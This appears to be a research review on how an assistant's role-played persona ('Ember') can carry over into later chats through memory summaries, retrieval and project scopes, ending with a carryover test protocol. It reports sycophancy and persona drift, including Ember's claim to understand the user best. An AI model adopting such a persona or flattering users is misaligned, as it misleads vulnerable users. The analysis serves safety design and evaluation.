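A qualification is less likely to be lost in a rewrite when it is stored in a fixed field. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with the source and degree of certainty in brackets and the other with labelled fields for the claim, its source, its certainty and its date. A model then had to compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the qualification survived in 30.3% of the records with fields and 14.4% of those with brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed text longer did not help.

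Repairing the prose afterwards didn't help either. In a pilot with ten notes, Kwon had the model restore qualifications it had dropped. It restored them in eight notes, usually in brackets, but the next compression removed them again, and none of the final results changed.

Fields work less well when a claim has two conflicting sources, because one source field has to hold both. Ember would similarly need two records, one for the user's choice of name and one for the assistant's claim. A designer would also need a field for whether something was stated, requested or role-played, which these experiments didn't include.

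The evidence for using fields to record emotion is weaker. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) proposes storing an emotion's topic, its intensity and whether it is positive or negative in separate fields. In a pilot with 176 memory objects, this made no difference to factual drift. It seemed to make emotional content more consistent, but the effect was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

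A plain instruction to keep attribution may help more than either kind of field. In a follow-up test, Zhan and colleagues marked one statement in each history and required the model to store it. The model gave too much authority to 55.8% of the statements that the user had not made. When the instructions also required it to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement, that share fell to 9.9%. The model still stored 98.6% of the user's own statements, compared with 98.2% before. This safeguard has the best evidence of those for summaries, and it requires only a longer prompt and somewhat longer memories.

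But the attribution may have little effect on a later model. In Kwon's access experiment, the unqualified claim that Alice was an administrator led all five models to wrongly approve 81% of requests. Adding "a user states" made a clear difference to only one of them. Writing that she was "probably" an administrator cut the rate to between 0% and 40%. By analogy, "The assistant said it is Ember" might still bring Ember back. "The assistant was pretending to be Ember" should be safer, so the summary has to record that the assistant was pretending as well as who was speaking.

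Separate labels are another option. In a full test from conversation to action, Zhan and colleagues attached an authority label to each memory, and unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero with almost no change in how often the agent completed legitimate tasks. An agent can check such a label before an action such as changing a booking, but a persona affects the wording and emphasis of every reply, so there is no single action to block.

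### Checking a summary against its sources

A product can also have a model compare each new summary with the chats before saving it, but such checks often miss errors. Liu and Zhao had three models check 391 real memories. Depending on the model and method, they accepted between 59% and 89% of those the history did not support. Showing the models more of the history helped them recognise valid memories but did not reliably help them reject invalid ones. With Gemma, acceptance of valid memories whose listed sources were incomplete rose from 58.0% to 95.5%.

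Longer checklists can make a model reject valid memories. When Liu and Zhao added four more details to verify, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, though Qwen's hardly changed. A product that used Gemma this way would have kept out Ember, but also nearly all valid memories.

*FACTWASH* (2026) uses narrower checks, comparing a stored sentence with its source passage to find seven specific faults, including a lost negation, condition, date, hedge or speaker. It predicted that the checks for negations, conditions and dates would work on new kinds of text, because they rely on a limited vocabulary, but that the checks for hedges and speakers would not. Kwon reports that automatic checks find only about half of the lost hedges and attributions, the losses most likely to turn Ember from a role into an identity.

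A more basic problem is that a checker that tests whether the chats support "The assistant is Ember" will pass the sentence, because the assistant said so, perhaps a dozen times. For any sentence about the assistant, the checker should instead determine who said it, whether they were playing a part, and whether it was meant to last beyond that conversation. In the Ember conversation, the assistant said it while playing a part that was meant to last only for "tonight".

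## Retrieving old conversations word for word

Verbatim retrieval searches the old chats themselves, so a product that uses only this method has no summary to check. The user's request to pretend stays in storage exactly as typed, but the model reads it only if the search returns it.

### How the search picks a passage

The product first cuts each old conversation into passages. An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, used windows of 512 characters that overlapped by 100. The system that Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *SAG-Mem-1.0 Technical Report* keeps messages whole and starts a new passage when the next message would take the current one past 512 tokens. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a new message arrives, the product turns it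 into a vector q as well and scores every stored passage p by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) ÷ (|q| |p|)

Here q · p is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |q| and |p| are the lengths of the vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The assistant product inserts the few passages with the highest scores.

In this invented example, each vector has four numbers, which stand for feelings, work, make-believe and spreadsheets. The message "I'm feeling low tonight" is (3, 1, 0, 0), and a question about adding up a column is (0, 1, 0, 3). Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers without simple meanings.

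| Passage from the evening with Ember | Vector | Score for feeling low | Score for the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's opening request to pretend | (1, 0, 3, 0) | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| The assistant's early question about savings | (1, 3, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Ember's sympathy about the exhausting job | (4, 2, 0, 0) | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Ember's claim to understand the user best | (3, 0, 1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.00 |

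If the product inserts at most two passages and requires a score of at least 0.7, the message about feeling low retrieves both Ember passages but not the request to pretend, which is the only passage that would explain them. The spreadsheet question retrieves nothing. The question about the job offer, at (1, 3, 0, 0), would retrieve the savings question with a score of 1.00 and Ember's sympathy with a score of 0.71, so the product would insert both a useful caution and a sample of the persona.

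Without the minimum score, the spreadsheet question would also retrieve two passages, one of them Ember's, because nothing else scored higher. An's system passes on the 15 best passages however poor they are. It declined to answer only 6.5% of 446 trick questions that the old conversations could not answer, compared with 15.0% for a version that stored extracted notes.

Many systems also search for matching words. Wu and colleagues take words from the best passages in a first search and use them in a second. In their example, the question is where Maya's mentor lives. The first search finds that her mentor is Leo, and a search for "Leo" then finds that he lives in Kyoto. If a message about feeling low retrieves a passage containing the name Ember, a second search for "Ember" could find the request to pretend, even though the request shares almost no words with the message. The second search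 would probably also find more of Ember's replies, since there are far more of them than requests to pretend.

### What the original wording keeps

An tested the value of original wording by changing what the memory stored while keeping the search method, answering model and judge the same. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long machine-written conversations, 43.9% of answers were right with verbatim passages and 28.0% with notes that a model had extracted. On a second benchmark, LongMemEval-S, the figures were 67.4% and 45.4%.

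The lost details can be very small. In one of An's examples, a programmer asks for type hints "everywhere", and a summary records only that the user prefers them. An tested this more directly by deleting random words or parts of words from the verbatim passages. Accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 43.9% with the full text to 9.0% with a fifth of it. The user's "pretend" is a single word that could also be lost, but these benchmarks test recall of facts and have no questions about whether a speaker was playing a part.

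A system can store a conversation word for word and still misinterpret it. *Semantic Anchoring in Agentic Memory* (2025) reports a failure in which a user complained sarcastically about getting another early flight. The system matched the word "flight", retrieved an earlier approval of a 6:30 departure and proposed another one. If only the tone of the evening showed that Ember was a game, a search could easily return the words with no sign that they were part of one.

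How the product splits the conversation into passages also matters. The user asked the assistant to pretend at turn one, and Ember's warmest lines came around turn fifty. The two would end up in different passages even if the product overlapped passages by 100 characters or kept messages whole.

### Old replies as examples to copy

Retrieved dialogue also gives the model something to imitate. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for context pollution, their term for a model relying too heavily on its own earlier replies. A judge model found it in 104 of 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote in 150 real conversations, or about 14%. In the most common form, the model kept to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something different. In one conversation, a user switched plotting methods, and the model carried over a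 setting from the old code, which broke the new code.

The team then took the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replaced all the earlier replies with filler of the same length, and had the model answer again. The judge found no pollution in any of the new answers. This was partly bound to happen, since a model can't repeat a false claim that is no longer in its context, but it suggests that the conversation's length was not the cause. In one answer, GPT-5.2 treated the filler as its own words and apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies.

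In those tests the old replies sat in the assistant's own turns. Passages from another conversation usually arrive as quotes in a search result or a block of memories, so the model may copy them less. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gives another reason to expect a weaker effect. It found that chat models predict the next word with more certainty after text they wrote themselves. For Llama 3.1 70B, certainty was higher when the model was playing the same persona that had written the text, and highest when both were the default assistant. Greater certainty doesn't necessarily mean more imitation, but Ember's lines might have less influence on a fresh assistant than on one already answering as Ember.

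There is better evidence that old dialogue passes on an attitude. In the tests by Bensal and colleagues, a model that read the whole earlier chat adopted the user's mistaken view on moral questions 15.5% of the time if the earlier assistant had been supportive and 5.3% if it had been critical. Both rates were lower than with any of the three memory systems, so the model was less sycophantic overall. But the ratio between the two rates, nearly three to one, was larger than with any of those systems, so more of the earlier assistant's stance carried over.

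A persona that rests only on old dialogue may also be easy to disrupt. In Fraile Navarro's experiment, conversation alone could sustain the Paul persona, but when a single heartbeat message replaced the conversation, all ten sessions failed in some way. Similarly, a few retrieved lines from Ember might have little effect once the user has asked two or three practical questions.

### Task agents that follow their own past answers

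Imitation can compound over many conversations. The most detailed study of this, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), examined three task-performing agents, run mostly on the small model GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and a third agent identifies types of attack on networks of connected devices. Before each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks, with their stored answers, to use as examples.

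As the memory grew, the retrieved tasks became more similar to the new ones, and the agents' answers became more similar to the stored answers. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. Similar tasks should have similar answers, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying. A further test with AgentDriver provides stronger evidence. The researchers kept the retrieved cases the same but replaced the agent's own stored answers with correct ones. The agent immediately performed better with the correct answers than with its own. The gap widened over time if the memory accepted every answer or used a lenient model to judge them, because mistakes in old answers became examples for new ones.

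The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed successfully under different rules for what to keep.

| What the memory kept | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every answer | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Answers that a model judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Answers that matched or came close to the known solution | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
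| The same, minus cases with a poor record as examples | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

The agents did worse when they stored every new case than when they stored none. The deletion rule in the last row removed a case once the agent had used it at least five times with poor results on average. This worked only when a reliable judge scored the results. When the lenient model scored them, the rule lowered AgentDriver's success from 37.0% to 34.0% and the network agent's from 60.7% to 53.1%. Deleting cases that the agents rarely retrieved was safer. It shrank the memories by at least 60% and never lowered success by more than 1.5 percentage points.

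Experience-following probably applies to an assistant's character too. A new message about feeling low is close to what the user wrote on Tuesday, so the search returns Ember's answers to nearly the same message. The task agents' answers most resembled the stored ones when the match was this close. Errors should also spread here, since a chat archive normally stores everything, including any later reply that sounds like Ember because of a retrieved passage.

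The remedies are harder to apply to a chat product because there is no correct answer to "I'm feeling low". The product would have to rely on a model's judgement or the user's ratings to decide what to delete. Deletion did harm when it relied on a model's judgement, and users might well rate Ember highly. Deleting passages that no search has returned for months would save space, but it would keep Ember's replies for exactly those users who often feel low. A chat assistant may also follow old conversations less closely than the agents followed past cases, because the agents received those cases as examples to work from, while a chat product generally presents old conversations as information.

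### Retrieval compared with summaries

No published experiment seems to have compared how much of a persona shift returns through retrieved passages with how much returns through a summary. The closest studies measure recall or sycophancy, so any comparison has to combine results from different settings.

**How often the shift is present.** If a product supplies its memory summary every time, a summary that mentions Ember brings Ember into every conversation. Retrieval does so only when the new message matches a stored passage involving Ember. Suppose that one conversation in ten is about feelings, that the summary adds 1 point of persona shift to each conversation, and that retrieved passages add 3 points to the one that matches. Over ten conversations, the summary adds 10 points and retrieval adds 3. A designer who looked only at the average would miss that retrieval adds all 3 points when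 the user feels low, which is when Ember's claim that nobody else understands them could do the most damage.

The evidence is mixed on how strongly an old conversation affects the model once it is retrieved. Bensal and colleagues varied the stored text and the accompanying instructions separately. With their usual instructions for using memories, sycophancy on moral questions was 31.2% for extracted entries and 21.4% for the whole chat. Summaries averaged 57% of the rate for extracted entries, or about 18%, which is fairly close to the rate for whole chats. The instructions mattered about as much as the text, since the rate for the whole chat was only 12.6% with a minimal prompt. When Jain and colleagues tested student chats and profiles, the direction of the results also differed between models. In *OP-Bench* (2026), more elaborate memory systems tended to over-personalise more, though the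 prompt encouraged the model to use what it remembered.

None of these tests used only a few selected passages, and selection could change the result considerably. The whole chat with Ember includes turns where the assistant asks about savings in its ordinary persona. A search for low mood leaves out those turns and returns the warmest lines, so two passages might bring back more of the Ember persona than all sixty turns would.

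A persona shift is easier to trace when the assistant retrieves old conversations than when it relies on a summary of them. Since January 2026, the sources panel beneath a ChatGPT reply has linked directly to the old conversations, according to TechRadar's *After today's big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* (2026). A user who wonders why the assistant sounds different can open the old chat and find, for example, a request to play a character. A sentence in a summary is harder to trace because it may draw on dozens of chats. But the link shows only what the search returned, not whether it changed the reply.

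**Cost.** An paid $3.84 for GPT-4o to answer 699 LoCoMo questions using verbatim passages and $2.41 using a rolling summary. But only 5.7% of the answers based on the summary were correct, so each correct answer cost nearly five times as much as with verbatim passages. An's summariser was basic, and the better summaries by Bensal and colleagues did not have this recall problem. Verbatim storage is also cheap to maintain. The main version of Wu and colleagues' system runs no model when it saves a conversation, whereas a summary needs one for every rewrite.

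Retrieval looks like the better choice for remembering ordinary facts about a user. It probably also carries persona shifts into fewer conversations, but it could make those conversations worse. Much of that risk depends on what the search is allowed to return.

### Choosing what the search returns

A product can retrieve only the user's messages, so the model has none of Ember's replies to imitate. Huang and colleagues tried this within single conversations by hiding all earlier replies from the model. The answers were modestly worse but stayed on topic about as well as before. Of the users' turns, 36.4% needed nothing from earlier in the conversation. But this search would miss the assistant's question about savings, as would a memory writer given only the user's messages.

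Replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary worked better in the same experiments, and often matched or beat keeping the replies in full. A memory system could do the same with an old chat by returning the user's words verbatim and replacing each reply with a note such as "The assistant, playing Ember at the user's request, sympathised." A model has to write the note and could get it wrong, but it works from the original reply and never has to rewrite the note. Nobody has tested how this affects persona carryover.

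Neighbouring messages can restore a frame that the cut removed if the frame is nearby. If it is fifty turns away, the product needs some way to connect distant messages. *ContextFact* (2026) groups turns by the fact they concern, and in one conversation it joined turns 3, 9 and 11 into a single memory about a stressful tournament. *We Are What We Remember* (2026), which is about long-running fictional characters, keeps the raw dialogue and links it to notes that distinguish the real user from a fictional avatar. An assistant would need a similar distinction between itself and a persona it adopts. The simplest version would attach the opening request to every passage from that conversation, which would add a dozen or so words each time.

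This works only if there was an opening request. If the user merely suggested a name and the assistant grew steadily warmer, no single line explains the change. A model would have to read the whole conversation to judge whether the assistant's manner had changed, and it might miss a change or see one that wasn't there.

Source labels are easier to provide. Wu and colleagues store the speaker and date with every message, and add calendar dates to phrases such as "yesterday" without changing the original words. The speaker's name becomes part of the searchable text, so a product that labelled the speaker "Ember" would make Ember's passages easier to find by name. The label "Assistant, playing a part" would be safer. But the system stores a statement and its later correction as separate passages, and labels don't help if the search misses the correction. "You can stop being Ember now" has little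 in common with a message about feeling low, so a search based on that message could return Ember's passages without the instruction to stop.

The main version of the same system offers another safeguard by having a model judge whether each passage supplies a fact needed for the answer. Ember's claim to understand the user best is similar in topic to a message about feeling low, but it supplies no such fact. The main version scored 83.1% on LoCoMo, compared with 77.1% for a version that uses cosine similarity and needs less computation, so the stricter test doesn't necessarily exclude useful memories. However, it was built for questions, and a message about feeling low may not contain one.

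Anthropic's Claude searches old chats when the user asks, while OpenAI's "Reference chat history" setting lets ChatGPT draw on them without being asked each time. When Willison examined Claude's search in September 2025, it had one tool for searching by content and another for listing recent chats.

If the assistant searches old conversations only when the user asks, a low mood alone doesn't bring Ember back, and the user knows that old material is entering the conversation. But the user has to remember that there is something to find. Someone weighing a job offer may well not think to ask for last week's question about savings, even though that passage would help most. A product could therefore search automatically but return only the user's own words and the labelled one-sentence notes, and include the assistant's full replies only when the user asks to see the old conversation.

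## Limiting where a memory applies

Even a search that returns only the user's own words can return them in the wrong conversation. What the user told Ember about feeling low doesn't belong in a report for their manager, even if the product labels it carefully. A memory's scope is the set of conversations in which the product can use it. That can be every conversation in the account, only those in one project or with one persona, or none.

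### From the whole account to no memory

With one memory for the whole account, the next day's assistant has access to the job dispute wherever the user brings up the offer. Any entry about Ember can also turn up in any conversation. Account-wide memory is usually the default. Anthropic turns memory on by default for personal plans, and Gemini's Memory setting is also on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

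A product can limit memory to a project, which is a folder that keeps related chats together with their files and instructions. ChatGPT gained this option in August 2025. Willison had asked that May for control over which older conversations the model uses, and welcomed the option in *ChatGPT release notes* as the most wanted addition to ChatGPT's memory.

But a project boundary separates chats by where the user opens them, not by what happens in them. The evening with Ember began in a general chat, so isolating a work project would protect only the work inside it. If the user had started complaining about the job within the work project, Ember might have appeared in the same project as the reports.

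An assistant could instead keep a separate memory for each persona, loading Ember's only when the user called for Ember. Gems, versions of Gemini with a name and instructions that the user chooses, partly work this way. Google says Personal Intelligence is not available in Gems for now, so a Gem answers without that personalisation. A ChatGPT project can serve the same purpose, because its instructions apply only there and override the user's general ones. OpenAI's example of project instructions begins "Act like my marketing mentor."

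A separate memory suits a character that someone sets up on purpose, like the role-player's. Ember emerged partway through an ordinary chat, so the product would have to detect a new character before it could give that character a separate memory. It would also need a rule for where to store the job dispute, since both Ember and the ordinary assistant need that information.

An assistant with no memory can't carry a persona shift into later conversations. But the user has to explain the dispute again every time, and the assistant can't remind them of Tuesday's question about savings.

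### What crosses a project boundary

The table shows what can pass in each direction in ChatGPT and Claude.

| Product and setting | Into the project | Out of the project |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, default memory, most plans | Saved memories and outside chats | The project's chats |
| ChatGPT, default memory, Enterprise and Edu | Saved memories, but not outside chats | Outside chats cannot refer to the project's chats |
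| ChatGPT, project-only memory | No memories or chats | No memories or chats |
| Claude, default | Account memory, but not other projects' memory | The project's memory |
| Claude, with "Use account memory" off | No account memory | No project memory |

According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, users must choose project-only memory separately for each project. When they switch an existing project to this setting, OpenAI removes that project's information from the memory used elsewhere, though the change can take a few hours.

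Claude now keeps project memory less separate by default than it once did. When Anthropic launched memory in September 2025, each project had its own memory, partly to keep confidential discussions out of general work. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page *How does Claude's memory work?* still described each project as separate from non-project chats. Memory now passes both ways between a project and the account unless the user prevents it.

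Two Claude projects still can't read each other's memory, but information about Ember could pass from a personal project to a work project in two steps. A general chat could use what the personal project remembers about Ember and save its own note to the account's memory, and the work project could then read that note. Claude's search is stricter because it covers either the chats outside projects or the chats in one project, so a search from the work project wouldn't find Ember's exact words in the personal project's chats.

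Gemini's equivalent of a project is the notebook. Li (2026) reports in *Notebooks are now available for free Gemini app users* that Gemini uses all the chats in a notebook when it responds, and that users can turn this memory off. Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps* calls the notebook a focused space but doesn't describe a boundary between it and the account's memory. Notebook chats probably feed that memory, because Google saves them under the same activity setting as other chats and Gemini's Memory draws on saved activity.

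Moving a chat into a project can carry its persona into the project's other chats. In ChatGPT, the moved chat takes on the project's instructions and files, and other chats in the project can then draw on it. If the user moves the evening's chat with Ember into a "Career" project, Ember could therefore appear in every later chat there about job applications. Moving the chat out again, where the settings allow it, stops the project from using it.

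Claude users can also move chats in and out of projects, but Anthropic's *How can I create and manage projects?* doesn't say whether memory already written from a chat moves too. If it doesn't, a note about Ember could remain where the chat used to be. In Gemini, a chat added to a notebook also appears in NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with documents, and the notebook's instructions on tone apply there too.

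Sharing a ChatGPT project permanently sets it to project-only memory, even if the owner later removes every other member. This keeps each member's personal memory out of the group's work, but ChatGPT can still draw on everyone's chats inside the project. One member's chat with Ember could influence ChatGPT's answers to a colleague. The colleague could also branch that chat, continuing a copy of it with Ember's replies still in the context window.

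On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, members of a shared project see its knowledge and instructions, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they share its memory. Notebooks shared through NotebookLM don't appear in the Gemini app.

### A persona with a project to itself

If the user likes Ember and gives the character a project with its own separate memory, Ember doesn't appear in work chats, but the persona may become stronger inside the project.

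In a hypothetical example, an account's memory might hold 40 entries, four of them about Ember, while the sealed project holds five, including the same four. Ember's share rises from 10% to 80% without any new conversations. The project also lacks contrary material from elsewhere, such as a note that the user was once grateful for blunt advice about a loan.

The earlier model of repeated summaries gives a similar result. When each rewrite kept nine tenths of the shift, the shift peaked at about 12 points if every fifth session involved Ember and approached 50 if every session did. If Ember has a sealed project, the four sessions in between no longer feed into the same summary, so the shift approaches 50 even if the user talks to Ember no more often.

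This is only a hypothesis, because a summary might keep a distinctive line about Ember through any number of spreadsheet sessions, so the other sessions might not dilute it. Techzine reported that Anthropic had tested a related question, whether Claude's memory could reinforce harmful conversation patterns or lead to excessive customisation. A researcher could test the hypothesis directly by running the same Ember sessions in a sealed project and in an account full of other work.

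One way to reduce the risk is to let a chat use relevant information from regular memory without letting its new messages personalise regular chats. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's locked chats already work this way. A project with the same rule would give Ember the entry about the job, including the cautions, while keeping Ember away from the user's reports. The drawback is that decisions would also stay inside the project. If the user told Ember that they had turned the offer down, the ordinary assistant would still be helping them negotiate it.

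### Reading memory and writing memory

An incognito chat is kept out of memory, which can mean that it doesn't read stored memory, doesn't write to it, or both. Reading and writing are separate controls.

| Reads | Writes | A shift already in memory | A shift that starts in this chat | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Can return and grow | Can reach later chats | Ordinary chats with memory on |
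| Yes | No | Can return, but this chat adds nothing to it | Ends with the chat | ChatGPT's personalised temporary chats |
| No | Yes | Stays out of this chat but remains stored | Can reach later chats | Gemini chats with Personal Intelligence off |
| No | No | Stays out of this chat but remains stored | Ends with the chat | ChatGPT's unpersonalised temporary chats, Claude's incognito chats, Gemini's temporary chats |

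In ChatGPT's original memory design, introduced in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, temporary chats didn't use memory. Since August 2026, users have been able to choose a temporary chat that reads existing memories but creates none, which may surprise people who remember the original design. Notebookcheck found this option on a free account as well as the paid plans OpenAI had named. Someone who opens a temporary chat to get a second opinion on the job offer could therefore get Ember's opinion again unless they first select "Unpersonalized".

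The opposite combination can mislead users too. Google warns that turning off Personal Intelligence doesn't stop Gemini from saving the chat and using it to personalise another one. A user might turn it off to get away from Ember but keep talking in the same mood, and the saved chat could then lead Gemini to adopt a similar persona later.

Claude also lets a user turn memory off for a single chat, which then neither uses memory nor adds to it. Unlike an incognito chat, it stays in the user's history, where later searches can find it. No note about Ember would enter memory, but Ember's original words could still reappear in a later chat if the user asked Claude to look up the conversation.

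Even a chat that doesn't read memory may receive other personal text. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, Claude can still see the user's custom styles and personal preferences in incognito mode, so a user who had written "You are Ember" in those preferences would still get the Ember persona. ChatGPT's unpersonalised chats leave out both memory and custom instructions.

The decision not to write a chat to memory isn't always final. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular chat that memory may then use, even if the chat started without personalisation. Claude's incognito chats can't become regular chats.

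A bigger problem for persona shifts is that ChatGPT and Claude require the user to choose one of these modes before the first message. At that point on Tuesday evening, the user was only planning to complain about work and had no reason to want a private chat. An option to exclude the conversation from memory after it ended would work better, though by then the user might want to keep Ember. Locking a ChatGPT conversation doesn't solve this, because it doesn't remove anything ChatGPT had already saved.

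The companies keep copies of these chats for a while. OpenAI may hold a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default, or longer if an Enterprise customer's retention policy requires it. Organisations can also export them. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, partly so that Gemini can use the last 24 hours as context for its replies. Legal duties can extend retention, and Anthropic may also keep content its safety systems flag.

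A retained copy isn't assistant memory unless the product gives it to the model in a later conversation. According to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, information from a temporary chat isn't saved for future personalisation. OpenAI makes a narrow exception to its memory controls for safety features, which may use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. This exception is meant to make the reply safer, so it is unlikely to carry Ember into a later conversation.

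### How often irrelevant memories intrude

Within any scope, the model may still use a memory where it doesn't belong. *PersistBench* tested 18 models for two such failures. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of the user's life inappropriately influences an answer about another. To test for the second failure, memory-induced sycophancy, the benchmark paired stored beliefs or traits with questions that called for a neutral answer.

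To create the memories, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent short lists of facts about a user, pair each list with a question, and then vary them. A judge model scored how badly three other models failed on each version, and a search procedure kept developing the versions that caused the worst failures. The researchers tried the top versions on three further models and padded most lists with unrelated entries, to an average length of ten. People then checked every case for realism. The final set had 200 cases for leakage, 200 for sycophancy and 100 in which using a memory would help. Each model received the memories in a system prompt based on those of real products.

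The table gives failure rates as percentages. In the last column, a failure means the model didn't make full use of a helpful memory.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Missed helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5 | 82.0 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 83.5 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
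| Grok 4 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking version | 91.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Median of all 18 | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

These rates are much higher than a user should expect in daily life, because the search selected cases that made models fail. Each model also answered every leakage and sycophancy question three times, and one bad answer counted as a failure, so a rate of 53% could mean that as few as 18% of individual answers were bad.

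GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 leaked little, but they also missed more than half of the helpful memories, so they may just have used memory less. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked about as rarely as Llama and missed almost nothing helpful, which shows that a model can limit leakage and still use helpful memories. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on leakage, which was lower with reasoning in the Kimi K2 family and higher in the Qwen3 family. None of these models is newer than 2025, and current ones may rank differently.

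Leakage depended on the content of the memories, and it fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when the researchers swapped memories at random between cases. Leakage was common when the question repeated a phrase from a memory (52.5%) or shared a broad theme with it (47.4%). In the same way, a question about whether to stay loyal to an employer could bring up Ember through the theme of loyalty.

The effect didn't fade in longer conversations either. The researchers put 150 of the questions at the end of longer chats, and failure rates stayed close to those for single questions, even when the earlier turns were about something else. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, practical questions moved a model back towards its usual character. The effect of a memory in the system prompt may not fade so easily, although the two studies measured different things.

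In the sycophancy cases in *PersistBench*, models failed most often (94.9%) when the question invited them to confirm how the user saw themselves. But the memories in those cases describe users. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model would confirm a stored description of itself as readily, so its failure rates can't be used as estimates for the Ember entry.

### Relevance filters

A relevance filter is a less strict boundary than a project. For each message, it selects which memories the model receives, whatever project the chat is in. *PersistBench* tested two kinds of filter.

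The first method kept only memories whose cosine similarity to the question passed a threshold, the same measure used to search old chats. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut average leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the rate of missed helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, so a threshold of 0.6 was little better than switching memory off.

In the second, a separate model chose the relevant memories. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, while missed helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, probably because the beliefs behind it were on topic and so passed the relevance filter.

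The same weakness would apply to Ember. A note that describes Ember as the confidant who understands the user best looks relevant whenever the user feels low, and the user's wish to resign is relevant to the job offer even if Ember encouraged that wish.

A product can also give the model every memory, along with rules for using them. The researchers tested several such prompts on five models. Telling the model to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced both failures but suppressed useful personalisation. A prompt that an optimisation program had refined using examples of failures achieved a better balance. Its instructions were to sort memories by relevance and never treat the user's beliefs as established fact. A designer could add that stored statements about the assistant are not instructions about who to be, though this wording is untested.

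Hard and soft boundaries lead to different mistakes, so it seems sensible to choose between them for each entry rather than for each conversation. The job dispute entry could be available across the account, with a model filtering for relevance, because the user would get worse help without it. The Ember entry could stay behind a hard boundary and load only when the user asks for Ember by name. If the product wrongly left it out, the user would only have to type the name.

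## Testing how much of a shift carries over

A designer can test whether a hard boundary keeps Ember out of a conversation about a job offer, along with many of the other guesses about what a stored entry does. The test uses two conversations. In the induction session, the tester deliberately causes a persona shift. The probe session is a later conversation with a new context window, where the tester looks for any part of the shift that memory has brought back.

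### The protocol

1. **Measure the baseline.** On a new account with nothing in memory, the tester puts a fixed set of questions and small tasks to the assistant.
2. **Run the induction session.** A scripted or simulated user takes the assistant through an evening like the one with Ember. The tester then copies the finished conversation and puts the same questions to the assistant in the copy. This gives the score at the end of induction.
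3. **Let the product write.** The real memory system stores whatever it normally would, and the tester saves a copy of the result.
4. **Open the probe session.** The tester starts a new conversation on an unrelated subject, such as a spreadsheet, and works the questions and tasks into it.
5. **Score the replies blind.** The scorer gets all the replies in random order, without knowing which memory the assistant had for each.
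6. **Repeat.** The tester runs the sequence on several accounts and continues some of them through further sessions.

In step 2, the model has to write its own replies. Ding and colleagues gave their 23 models transcripts from donated sessions, so it is still unknown how far each model would shift over a long session in which it wrote the replies itself.

Step 3 matters because typing "The assistant is Ember" into memory by hand would test only the sentence's effect once it is in memory. The wait before the probe session depends on the product. With Claude's current memory, the probe can follow immediately, but with the older daily summary, it has to wait at least a day.

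The tester's messages in step 4 must not mention Ember or invite the old tone, because a character that returns at the user's prompting isn't carryover. Questions on an unrelated subject work if the product supplies its whole summary every time. If it searches old chats instead, a spreadsheet question will probably retrieve nothing from that evening, and the product will look safer than it is. Such a product also needs probes about the job offer and about feeling low, each scored separately. Probe sessions should be short, because after ten turns a tester might be measuring a shift that the session itself produced. *SycEval*, a test of sycophancy summarised in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), found that a model that has given in to a user often keeps agreeing in later turns.

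A probe also shouldn't change the memory it measures. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of personal agents, starts each probe from a saved checkpoint and writes nothing back. An outside tester can approximate this with ChatGPT's personalised temporary chats, which read memory without adding to it. If a product has no such mode, the tester needs a separate account for each probe.

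The further sessions in step 6 show whether a shift fades or builds up. Suppose the probe score is 24 points above normal after the evening with Ember and 12 points above after one more session, about spreadsheets. About half of the shift has carried over through the memory, so the estimate of r, the fraction that survives each rewrite of a summary, is about 0.5.

### Controls

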